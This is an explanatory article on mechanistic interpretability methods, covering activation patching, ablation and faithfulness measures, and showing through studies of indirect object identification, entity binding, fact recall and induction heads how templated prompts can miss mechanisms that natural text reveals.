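# Testing explanations of language model mechanisms on templated prompts and on natural text

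## Mechanistic hypotheses, templates and natural text

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that explains a machine learning model's behaviour by the computations inside it. Its explanations are mechanistic hypotheses, which are claims about which internal parts of a model produce a behaviour, and by what steps. Researchers usually test these claims on sentences they built for the purpose. A template is a fixed sentence frame with slots that a program fills from word lists, and each resulting sentence is a templated prompt. Natural text is text that people wrote for some purpose other than the experiment, such as the paragraphs of a web corpus. Researchers need separate experiments to determine whether an explanation found on templated prompts also covers natural text.

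A much-studied case is indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, asked how GPT-2 small, an early and small language model from OpenAI, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink; John is the subject, and his name occurs twice. The model does this well. Over 100,000 templated prompts it gave the indirect object a higher score than the subject 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues proposed that it follows a three-step algorithm:

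1. Find all the names in the sentence (John, Mary, John).
2. Discard the name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The model's answers alone cannot establish how it chooses a name. A model that used the grammar to name whoever is not the subject of the last clause would give the same answers on these prompts as a model that only looked for repetitions. Telling the two apart requires using different prompts or examining the model's internal computation.

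### Activations, layers and attention heads

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). GPT-2 small has twelve layers with twelve heads each. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then passes on a mixture of information from the positions with high weight. The head is said to "attend" to those positions. The MLP works on each position separately. Heads and MLPs read from a shared running sum, the residual stream, and add their outputs to it. The vector a component produces for a given input is its activation. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the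 final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that particular heads carry out the algorithm. "Duplicate token heads" at the second "John" attend to the first and write a signal into the residual stream that the name has occurred before. "S-inhibition heads" carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it lowers the attention that later heads pay to "John". "Name mover heads" then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The account covers 26 heads, including some supporting classes. It does not explain the MLPs, although the model could no longer do the task when the researchers removed every MLP after the first.

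### Activation patching

Activation patching is the main tool behind such claims. It replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run and measures the change in output. The second run uses a counterfactual prompt, which differs from the original in the feature under study. For the running example it could be "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". The experiment goes as follows:

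1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the logits.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt and store the activation of one component, say the output of a single attention head.
3. Run the original prompt again with the stored activation in place of the head's own, let the later layers compute onward from there, and record the logits.

If the scores shift toward "John", the head carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. If nothing changes, either the head carries no such information or some other component makes up for the loss. Repeating the procedure for every head shows which heads matter.

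The copying can also go the other way. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) run the model on the altered prompt and restore one activation from the original run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions test different things. Putting a counterfactual activation into the original run shows whether the behaviour depends on the original activation. Putting the original activation into the counterfactual run shows whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. If either of two heads can do the job alone, replacing one of them in the original run changes nothing, so a researcher who patched heads one at a time, and only in that direction, would miss both.

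The usual measure of the output is the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one. Here it is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on the task. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so on a prompt with that difference, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". The subtraction also removes influences that don't affect the choice between the two names. For example, a head that raises the score of every name equally would change the probability of "Mary" but not the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the logit difference can rise either because the right answer's score rose or because the wrong answer's score fell, and that a patch that merely damages the model can produce the second effect. They advise looking at the separate scores too.

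### Ablation, circuits and faithfulness

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to an average over many prompts, or to its value on another prompt. Wang and colleagues found that setting activations to zero gave noisy results. They suggest this is because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the usual average as a constant. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names ("John and Mary … Charlie", for instance), which keep the information that a name belongs at a certain place but not which name occurs twice.

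A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, on the researcher's claim, carries out a task. To test the claim, the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and checks how much of the behaviour survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define this faithfulness as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

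where m is the average logit difference, G the full model, C the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ the "empty circuit", the model with all its components ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's logit difference, and 0 means that it does no better than the empty circuit.

In an invented example, the full model has a logit difference of 4. The researcher ablates components by replacing their values with those from the counterfactual prompt in which Mary gives the drink. Ablating every component in effect runs the model on that prompt, and the logit difference is −4. The circuit alone has a logit difference of 2, so its faithfulness is (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6/8, or 0.75. With the same baseline, a circuit that scored the two names equally would still get 4/8, or 0.5, so a middling value is weaker evidence than it looks.

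Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) note in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that faithfulness can exceed 1 or fall below 0. It can exceed 1 because some components work against the right answer. For example, GPT-2 small has "negative name mover heads" that lower the score of the name they attend to, and a circuit without them can perform better than the full model.

Published figures also come from different formulas. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit reached 87% of the full model's performance, based on a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's 3.56. They did not subtract an empty-circuit baseline, so the 87% is not comparable with a 0.87 computed by the formula above. Changing the ablation method can also reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods, as it did in earlier work cited by Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) in their paper on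 *CircuitKIT*, a software toolkit for circuit analysis.

### Why researchers use templates

Templates make all of these measurements easier. They simplify scoring because the person who writes the template decides the right answer and can choose word lists that make it a single token. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study of GPT-2 small, gives this as one reason for choosing indirect object identification.

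Token positions also line up across templated prompts. In the running example the second "John" is always the tenth token, so a researcher can average a head's activation at "the second mention of the subject" over hundreds of prompts without searching for it. For this reason, Wang and colleagues used only one-token names, places and objects. They computed their averages within each template because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another. Positions don't line up this way in natural text, where a name may take three tokens and appear anywhere in a paragraph. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) present a method for inputs of varying length and observe that realistic datasets are "not nearly this templatic".

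Patching needs pairs of prompts that differ in only one feature. With a template, the researcher can make such a pair by changing one slot. In a newspaper paragraph, changing a name may leave a later pronoun mismatched or contradict a fact that the model has learned about the person. Seth and colleagues call constructing well-formed pairs the practical bottleneck that has largely confined the search for circuits to a few standard tasks.

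Finally, templated prompts are easy to produce in large numbers. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates and a list of 100 first names, which allows 9,900 ordered pairs of names per template, before any choice of place or object. Mueller and colleagues generated 40,000 prompts for the same task. Samples of that size make the averages more stable without adding variety to the sentences. Every prompt in Wang and colleagues' set introduces two people, repeats one of their names once, and stops just before the other name should appear.

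### What a result is relative to

A patching result describes the difference between two prompts of the kind the researcher used. Patching does not detect components that behave the same way on both prompts, however important they are. In the running example, these include any components that identify the sentence as English or indicate that a name should come next. The choice of contrast therefore determines what the experiment can find. The table below adapts Heimersheim and Nanda's list of contrasts for this task. The original prompt has the names in the order "John and Mary … John".

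| Names in the counterfactual prompt | What differs from the original | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | Who gives and who receives | Both the identity and the position of the indirect object |
| Mary and John … Mary | The two names trade places throughout | The identity of the indirect object, but not its position |
| Alice and Bob … Alice | The names, with the same pattern of repetition | Where the model represents the names themselves |
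| John and Mary … Alice | No name occurs twice | Components that depend on the repetition |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the names, and no repetition | All the components relevant to the task |

The effect is large in practice. Zhang and Nanda tried two ways of altering the prompt on the same model and task. When they altered the second mention of the subject, patching missed most of the three main name mover heads, but when they altered the first two names, almost every technique they tried found all three. Mueller and colleagues say that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. If it replaces a name with a random one, they point out, the experiment tests how the model picks the right name over a random name, not how it produces the right name in the first place.

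The kind of prompt also limits what a test can show. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a model that discards repeated names should do worse when both names are repeated. To test this, they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the statement that John and Mary went to the store and the one in which John gives something away. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the share of prompts on which the model scored the subject above the indirect object rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John again instead, that share was only 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the change.

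This is good evidence for the hypothesis, which predicted a failure that a purely grammatical rule would not predict. But the model still scored the right name higher on more than three quarters of the altered prompts. The three steps do not explain how, since they discard both names on these prompts. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which could not happen in the original templates and which the circuit analysis had not covered.

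A prompt variant is an altered prompt set that keeps the task but changes the wording, length, order or subject matter. Results on variants are mixed. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that models use different circuits for different templates of the same task. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), however, a circuit for grammatical agreement carried over to other templates and to naturalistic sentences.

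### Unusual prompts and unusual internal states

An experiment can also take a model out-of-distribution, meaning outside the conditions in which it normally works. The term applies to two different things.

The prompt can be unlike ordinary text. To check what some of their heads do in general, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on sequences of 100 random tokens, each sequence repeated once. Nobody writes such text, but the researchers didn't alter the model's internals, so every activation was the one the model computes for that input. Templated sentences are less unusual. They are grammatical English, but they pack two names and a repetition into a dozen or so words. How far templates depart from ordinary text varies by task.

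The internal state can also be unusual. The prompt may be ordinary, but the intervention creates activations that no prompt would produce. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of altering the second mention of the subject: replacing it with the other name, and adding random noise to its vector. On unaltered prompts, the name mover heads placed on average 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object. Replacing the name kept this pattern, with the roles of the two people reversed. Under noise, the heads spread their attention over both names, 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other. The noise removed the information about who gave the drink, as intended, but Zhang and Nanda offer this result as tentative evidence that it also disturbed the way the heads work. They have the same concern about any intervention that feeds unusual inputs to a model or its internal layers, including ablation.

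Altering a model's internal state can also change which components it relies on. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, far less than they expected, because other heads that normally contribute little had taken over the copying. A researcher who studied only the ablated model would have described a mechanism that the intact model hardly uses.

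Patching with a counterfactual prompt avoids the crudest form of this problem, because the model produces each inserted activation on some input. The combination of activations may still be new, as when one head's activation comes from a sentence in which Mary gives the drink and the rest come from a sentence in which John does. Such a mixture can activate a hidden pathway, a part of the model that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under an intervention. This can also happen on natural text, because setting a head to zero in the middle of a newspaper paragraph gives the later layers a state that the paragraph may never produce on its own.

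## Why a change of prompt can change the mechanism

A language model can have several mechanisms for the same task, and the prompt affects how much each contributes to the answer. Training adjusts a model to predict the next token but doesn't limit it to one way of doing this, so a mechanism that works well on some inputs can persist beside one that works well on others. If a researcher's prompts all favour the same mechanism, the researcher will find that one and miss the rest, even if every measurement is correct.

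In an invented example, mechanisms A and B both raise the score of the right answer. On short prompts, A adds 3 to the logit difference and B adds 0.2. On long prompts, A adds 0.5 and B adds 2. A researcher who uses only short prompts sees that ablating B lowers the logit difference only from 3.2 to 3.0, so they leave B out of the circuit. With an empty-circuit baseline of 0, that circuit has a faithfulness of 3/3.2, or 0.94, on short prompts. On long prompts its faithfulness is 0.5/2.5, or 0.2, which the researcher can't detect by testing only short prompts.

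Researchers have found real cases in tasks as different as matching items in a list, completing facts and copying text.

### Matching items in a list

To answer "Who loves pie?" after reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model has to connect "pie" with "Ann" and not with "Pete". Researchers call this entity binding, and the items that one clause ties together an entity group. According to *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), the first proposal was that models tag the members of a group with a shared label, and later work proposed that the label encodes the group's place in the order. On this positional view, the model finds that "pie" is in the second clause and returns the name from that clause.

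The best evidence for it came from prompts with two or three groups. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested it on lists of up to 20 groups against two alternatives. They define the three mechanisms by what the model stores before it retrieves the answer:

- The positional mechanism stores the place of the queried group in the list and returns the item at that place.
- The lexical mechanism stores the queried item and returns whatever is bound to it.
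- The reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer itself and returns the answer if it occurs in the text.

The reflexive mechanism gets around a limit of the architecture. A model can't attend to later words, so when it processes "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it has no information about "tea" yet. It can't mark "Tim" with "tea" and then search for that mark when the question is "Who loves tea?". But the position of "tea" can attend to "Tim" and hold a pointer back to the name, which the model then retrieves using the word "tea" in the question.

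On an ordinary prompt all three mechanisms give the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of prompts like this one:

| | Original prompt | Counterfactual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Clause 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Clause 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Clause 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
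| Right answer | tea | pie |

They patched the residual stream vector at the final token from the counterfactual run into the original run. They did this at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer, where the vector holds the information for finding the item but not yet the item. Each mechanism then predicts a different output:

- If the vector stores a position, it stores "second clause", because the counterfactual question is about the second clause. The second clause of the original prompt gives "jam".
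- If it stores the queried item, it stores "Ann". In the original prompt Ann loves "ale".
- If it stores a pointer to the answer, the pointer leads to "pie", which the original prompt also contains.
- If the patch has no effect, the model still answers "tea".

The output "pie" is ambiguous, because the model would also produce it if the patched vector already contained the finished answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the counterfactual answer to a word that the original prompt lacks, such as "cod". A vector containing the finished answer would still make the model output "cod", but a pointer to "cod" would fail because the word isn't in the prompt. The model did not answer "cod" in this test, but it did when they patched one layer later, after retrieval, so it can answer with a word from outside the prompt.

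With 20 groups, the positional mechanism still controlled the output for groups at the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the patched model's answers. Many of the other answers followed the lexical or reflexive mechanism. Most of the rest named an item from a group near the one the positional mechanism indicated, so the positional signal was still present but too imprecise to identify a single group. This weakening in the middle grew steadily as the researchers lengthened the list from 3 groups to 20.

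The form of the question also affected which mechanism the model used. To supplement position, it relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its clause, as in "Who loves tea?", and mainly on the lexical one when the answer came last. Two researchers who used the same list but asked different questions could therefore reach different conclusions about how the model searches it.

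Other changes to the prompt made little difference. Choosing at random among 12 phrasings for each clause ("is stored in box A", "ended up in box A") did not change the pattern. Longer lists also make longer prompts, so the researchers padded the shorter prompts to the length of a 20-group prompt. The results were close to those without padding, which suggests that the number of groups is the main cause, although large amounts of filler text do shift the balance between the mechanisms. A researcher who had varied only the wording would have found a stable mechanism and had no reason to suspect that it depended on list length.

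### How well a mixture fits

Gur-Arieh and colleagues turned the account into a formula that predicts the model's output after a patch. If the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to groups p, l and r, the score of the item in group i is

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r]

In the example above, p is 2, l is 1 and r is 3. N is a bell curve centred on group p, with a width σ that depends on where p is in the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive terms each raise the value for a single group. The weights w set how strongly each mechanism counts. The researchers fitted the weights and the width to data from Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. They used all 8,000 combinations of p, l and r in a 20-group list and averaged 150 patches for each. They fitted the formula on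 70% of the combinations and kept the rest for validation and testing.

They then compared the predicted probabilities with the model's own. The score was one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between two distributions, so 1 means identical and 0 means no overlap. Each clause in the prompts described one performer, one kind of music and one instrument.

| Account of the model's choice | Answer first in its clause | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
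|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Position alone, all probability on one group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Position alone, spread as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Lexical and reflexive, without position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Uniform guess over all groups | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

On average, the mixture scores 0.95, the older positional account 0.44 and a uniform guess 0.50. The positional account can score below a uniform guess because it puts all its probability on one group and scores nothing when the model chooses another, whereas a uniform guess always gives the chosen group some probability. On the larger Qwen2.5 7B, the positional account and the uniform guess scored about the same. Much of the older account's low score comes from picking out a single group. A positional signal that spreads over neighbouring groups scores far higher, though still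 well below the mixture.

All these scores come from patched runs, in which the three signals point to different groups, whereas in an ordinary run they point to the same one. When the researchers built pairs in which position agreed with whichever other mechanism mattered most for the question, the model consistently gave the answer both pointed to. The 0.44 is therefore evidence about how the model finds an answer, but it is little evidence about how often the answer is right.

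### The same mechanisms in other models

The balance also depends on the model. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, applied the same kind of patch to 22 models, using lists of 20 groups. Among the answers that one of the three mechanisms explained, the positional mechanism accounted for 65% in Qwen2.5 72B and 22% in Gemma-4 2B.

The difference correlates with how a model represents token order. Rotary positional encoding builds the distance between tokens into the attention calculation. In all the models that apply it uniformly across layers, the positional mechanism explained the largest share of the answers. In hybrid models, which vary the encoding from layer to layer, the lexical or the reflexive mechanism explained the largest share. The gap between the two groups was small. By the reported ratios, the lowest positional share among the uniform models was about 37%,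 and the highest among the hybrids was about 35%.

Models from different companies differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models with the same size and training settings. In the model with uniform encoding, the ratio of positional answers to lexical or reflexive ones was 0.30. Restricting half the layers to nearby tokens raised the ratio to 0.40. Also removing the positional encoding from the other layers lowered it to 0.14. This is good evidence that the encoding causes the shift, though it comes from one task. The measured balance between mechanisms therefore depends on the model as well as the prompts.

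The prompts in these studies are also lists of similar clauses. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) argues that the earlier accounts do not explain how models handle connected text, where different sentences describe different relations of the same person. It proposes that models organise this information as a grid, with one cell for each entity-relation pair. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that newer frontier models succeed at a binding task that the smaller models it examined fail, and suggests that the newer models may have developed more sophisticated mechanisms.

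### Recalling a fact or inferring it from the name

In the binding experiments, the researchers knew which prompts differed because they had changed the number of groups or the question. Prompts that look alike can also trigger different mechanisms. A model may correctly complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored her birthplace, or only because it associates Swedish-sounding names with Sweden.

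Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, argued that earlier studies had mixed these cases. In 2022 Meng and colleagues had used facts that GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, completes correctly. They found that MLPs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, had a decisive effect on the answer, and concluded that these MLPs recall the fact. To test whether this holds for every kind of correct answer, Saynova and colleagues sorted prompts into four scenarios:

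| Scenario | Example from GPT-2 XL | How the researchers selected it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → Singapore | Correct and confident answer, well-known subject, no heuristic detected |
| Heuristics | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" → Japan | Invented subject, confident answer, one type of heuristic detected |
| Guesswork | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → Russia (in fact Berlin) | Little-known subject, unstable answer |
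| Generic text | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → the | Wikipedia sentence that does not call for a fact |

An answer counted as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the prompt, and as guesswork if it appeared there for only one. A subject counted as well known if its Wikipedia page had more than 1,000 views, because earlier work had found that models are more likely to have memorised popular facts.

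Three filters tested for heuristics. The first checked whether the answer repeated part of the subject's name. The second tested for name bias by having the model complete "[name] is a common name in the following country:". If the original answer was among the top ten completions, the name alone might have produced it. The third tested for prompt bias, where the answer comes from the wording of the prompt, by replacing the subject with a word such as "He" or "It". For example, GPT-2 XL gives "Canada" as the citizenship of an invented person called Balo Windhair, and this filter flagged the answer as prompt bias.

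The researchers then applied causal tracing to each scenario. This is a form of activation patching that adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's name, restores one internal state at a time, and measures how much of the answer's lost probability returns. The results differed:

- For exact recall, restoring the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject had a clear effect, as in the earlier work.
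- For guesswork, the late layers at the final token of the prompt mattered most.
- For heuristics, no single position stood out.
- For generic text, the late layers at the final token mattered, and the MLPs at the subject did not.

A separate experiment blocked attention from the final token to the subject. In GPT-2 XL, this reduced the probability of the answer by up to 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text. There was no such drop for heuristics, where the model seems to produce its answer mainly in the MLPs at the final token.

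When Saynova and colleagues pooled 330 prompts for exact recall, 340 for heuristics and 330 for guesswork, the average again showed the peak at the subject. From the average alone, a researcher would have concluded that the model recalls facts there, although 67% of the prompts did not show that pattern when Saynova and colleagues analysed them separately. They suggest that exact recall may dominate the average because the model gives those answers higher probabilities. A larger sample of the same mixture would have given a more precise estimate of the same misleading average.

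### What the CounterFact dataset contained

The earlier conclusion rested on 1,209 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements, that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. Saynova and colleagues applied their filters to the same prompts and flagged 510 that the model may have answered using heuristics: 335 for prompt bias, 155 for name bias and 20 for both. Some prompts suggest the answer by their wording alone. For example, one that ends "professionally plays the sport of ice" leads to "hockey" whoever the subject is.

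In 365 prompts, the subject had fewer than 1,000 page views, so memorisation is unlikely. The heuristic filters had already flagged 172 of these prompts. About 478 prompts, or 40% of the total, had a well-known subject and no detected heuristic, so they may reflect exact recall.

These counts could be too high or too low. CounterFact has only one prompt for each fact, so the researchers could not check whether an answer survives paraphrasing, and some of the 478 may be guesses. The name filter flagged more than four in five of the person names it could check. A model might complete the sentence about where Astrid Lindgren's name is common with "Sweden" because it has stored her birthplace, and the filter would then misclassify recall as a heuristic. The researchers say that the filters show only that a heuristic is possible.

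The filters also miss cases. GPT-2 XL gave 1,771 confident completions for invented subjects that none of the filters accounted for, although there was no fact to recall. Tracing results also differed between high-probability and low-probability answers within the scenarios, so part of the contrast between the scenarios may reflect the strength of the prediction rather than its source.

The central result doesn't depend on exact counts, however. Given only the tracing results, a simple classifier identified which of four scenarios applied 72% to 78% of the time across GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, compared with 25% by chance. Prompts that differ in little more than the subject's name can therefore produce measurably different computations, and checking that the answer is correct doesn't distinguish between them.

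### Copying tokens and copying words

Prompts can rule out a mechanism by omitting the information it uses, as in studies of copying. Language models copy repeated text with induction heads, which are attention heads that attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Researchers often study these heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-2 small, because only copying can predict the second half.

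Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that four models with seven or eight billion parameters have two kinds of induction head. Token induction heads copy one token at a time. Concept induction heads copy whole words and names, including those that the model splits into several tokens. Feucht and colleagues identified the concept heads as follows, here for the word "waxwing", which consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing":

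1. Write a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then repeat the string up to and including "w".
2. Make an altered prompt by replacing everything in the first half with other random tokens, so that there is nothing to copy.
3. Take one head's output at the token just before the second "w" in the original prompt and patch it into the altered prompt.
4. Measure how much the probability of "ax" rises after the "w".

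At the patched position, the next token is "w", so a head that raises the probability of "ax", the token after that, must carry information about more than the next token. To find token heads, the researchers replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token. They also checked whether heads could carry several random tokens ahead, but the largest such effects were at most a third as large as those for names. This suggests that concept heads carry meaningful units rather than arbitrary runs of tokens.

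The attention patterns fit this description. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attend to "window" and concept heads attend to "ane", the end of the word. Few heads were among the top scorers of both types.

The researchers then ablated each set of heads by replacing its activations with averages over ordinary documents. The model had to reproduce or transform a list of ten items. Llama-2-7b gave the clearest result:

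| Task | After ablating token heads | After ablating concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Copying English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Translating into English, giving synonyms or antonyms | Unaffected | Accuracy drops |

Ablating either set of heads alone had no effect on copying English words, because both sets can copy them. On random tokens, the same ablations make the token heads look indispensable and the concept heads irrelevant. Both results are right for their own prompts, but it would be wrong to infer from the random tokens that a model without token heads could no longer copy English, or that the concept heads play no part in copying.

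After Feucht and colleagues ablated 32 token heads in Llama-2-7b, the model paraphrased sentences instead of repeating them word for word, changing "in many cases" to "many times", for example. Llama-3-8b similarly replaced a loop in a short computer program with a more compact expression that does the same thing. The researchers also took the outputs of concept heads on a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt and patched them into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. The model then gave the word from the first prompt, but in Chinese. The concept heads seem to carry a word's meaning in a form that the model can express in different languages, and a random string has no such meaning.

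The two kinds of head are less cleanly separated in some models. In OLMo-2-7b, ablating concept heads also made the model worse at copying random tokens. In Pythia-6.9b, ablating token heads impaired translation, synonyms and antonyms. The researchers have no firm explanation, but they note that Pythia was trained on less than a sixth as much text as any of the other models and that its two kinds of head may not have fully separated. The main tests also used artificial lists, and the paraphrases are individual examples. These results show that tests on random strings can miss a mechanism, but they don't measure how much each kind of head contributes when a model processes ordinary prose.

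### What may have changed

On a new set of prompts, the parts of the model named in the original hypothesis may function as before, they may function differently, or other parts may perform the task instead. Each outcome affects the hypothesis differently.

If the same parts of the model perform the same function on both prompt sets, the hypothesis covers both. This is probably true of binding with reworded clauses, since the answers after patching followed the same pattern. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), a study of 13 models, looks for shared parts directly and describes attention heads whose outputs correspond to words that name the task. For the prompt "The capital city of Japan is", some of these heads' outputs correspond to words like "cities". A head that did this for every way of posing the task would be a shared part with the same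 function throughout.

If the same components behave differently, the list of components is still correct, but the description of the steps needs revision. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports such a case for indirect object identification in several languages. The circuits had components in common, but the signals they used depended on the language, which comparing lists of heads would not have revealed.

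If different parts of the model perform the task on the new prompts, the original hypothesis may be correct for its own prompts, but the new prompts need another one. The clearest example here is Llama-2-7b, where ablating either of two sets of heads damages one of two tasks, copying random tokens or translating words, and spares the other. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* also found distinct circuits for different formats of the English indirect object task. In a common intermediate case, the circuit for one prompt variant works on a second, but the second variant's circuit fails on the first. Rai and colleagues attribute this either to one mechanism containing the other or to partial overlap.

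The binding results do not show which of these happens as a list grows. The patch at the final token replaces the whole residual stream vector, so it separates the signals without identifying the components that produce them. When the listed items were patched in Gemma 2 2B, the reflexive information there affected the output in layers 6 to 12, and the positional and lexical information in layers 12 to 19, so the reflexive mechanism depends at least partly on earlier layers. The positional and lexical mechanisms could still use the same heads with different strengths, or separate heads in the same layers. Distinguishing these possibilities would require patching the heads one by one.

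## Setting the scope of the claim and choosing the test prompts

Before choosing prompts, a researcher has to decide which inputs the hypothesis should cover. The claim "GPT-2 small discards the repeated name in sentences of this form" covers only sentences that fit a template, whereas "GPT-2 small finds indirect objects by discarding repeated names" also covers dialogue, newspaper paragraphs and sentences about three people. An experiment on the template can establish the first claim while leaving the second almost untested.

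### How much a narrow account is worth

Many circuits researchers treat a complete explanation of a model's behaviour on a narrow set of prompts as a sound first result. Templates have practical advantages, and the explanation has a clearly defined scope and identifies particular heads that later experiments can examine on other text. Sometimes the behaviour to be explained is also narrow, such as a strange answer a model gives to only one kind of question.

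Christopher Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued in a forum discussion that explanations that hold only on a narrow range of inputs are much more worrying than incomplete explanations of a model's general behaviour. He wants to know whether models will be safe on inputs unlike the ones researchers have tested, and it is unclear to him how an understanding limited to a few inputs helps with that.

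He compares the two kinds of explanation to two tables about proteins. The first lists how strongly each protein binds, and the second lists which proteins block which others in practice. One can use the first table to predict what happens in an unusual mixture. One can also derive the second table from the first, given a list of the proteins that normally occur together, but can't derive the first from the second.

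Olah also describes once studying how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. He saw clear patterns at once, but his explanation did not hold on the full range of training text, because the components he had identified were often mainly doing other things. He calls this a very casual investigation and gives no measurements, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often. He suspects superposition, in which a model has more functions than neurons and heads, so several functions share the same ones. Narrow prompts may activate only one of these functions, so he might even prefer to train a small model on the narrow task alone, where nothing else overlaps with it.

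Olah accepts that narrow prompt sets allow a lot of progress, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. It is about whether the components do much the same thing on other inputs. Describing a neuron as a golden retriever detector needs refining if the neuron really detects floppy ears in several breeds, but is misleading if it mostly responds to something unrelated. Olah thinks that most induction heads mainly do induction, based on informally looking at their behaviour on many random pieces of text. A researcher can test any component on other inputs, so a narrow account is a reasonable place to start as long as the researcher states which prompts it covers.

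### What the claim should state

Two recent papers recommend stating claims more explicitly. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causality in interpretability, uses three terms from causal inference and adds a question about where the conclusions transfer. The right-hand column below applies the terms and the question to the indirect object circuit.

| What to state | Meaning | For the indirect object circuit |
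|---|---|---|
| Estimand | The exact quantity that would answer the question | The average logit difference on the 15 templates when every attention head outside the circuit is ablated |
| Intervention class | The manipulations that the claim refers to | Replacing activations with averages over sentences with three unrelated names |
| Equivalence class | The hypotheses that the evidence cannot tell apart | On these templates, "discard the repeated name" and "discard the name mentioned last" give the same answers |
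| Transfer conditions | Where the conclusion should also hold | Other sentences with two people and one repeated name, but not yet paragraphs |

The equivalence class is the most useful entry for choosing prompts, because a good variant separates hypotheses that the original prompts could not. Wang and colleagues created such a variant by adding a sentence about Mary. John was still the last name mentioned, so the model's lower score is evidence against a rule based only on the last name.

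Joshi and colleagues also describe a limit on what patching and ablation can show. If changing an activation makes a model refuse harmful requests, the experiment shows that the change affects refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the model has no other refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against new ways of tricking the model.

In *Position*, a paper on disclosing assumptions, Lin and Liu (2026) ask authors to say whether a claim is causal and to name the strategy that supports it. They also ask authors to list the strategy's assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. For activation patching, they list three assumptions: the circuit includes all the causal pathways, patching doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and the output measure reflects the property under study. A high faithfulness score doesn't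 establish any of these by itself.

They examined ten papers and found no dedicated section on such assumptions, although six papers discussed them in part. They chose the ten deliberately, so the count is not an estimate for the whole field. They also found none in a follow-up on 30 papers, but this is weak evidence because the two coders worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have seen a section in the main text.

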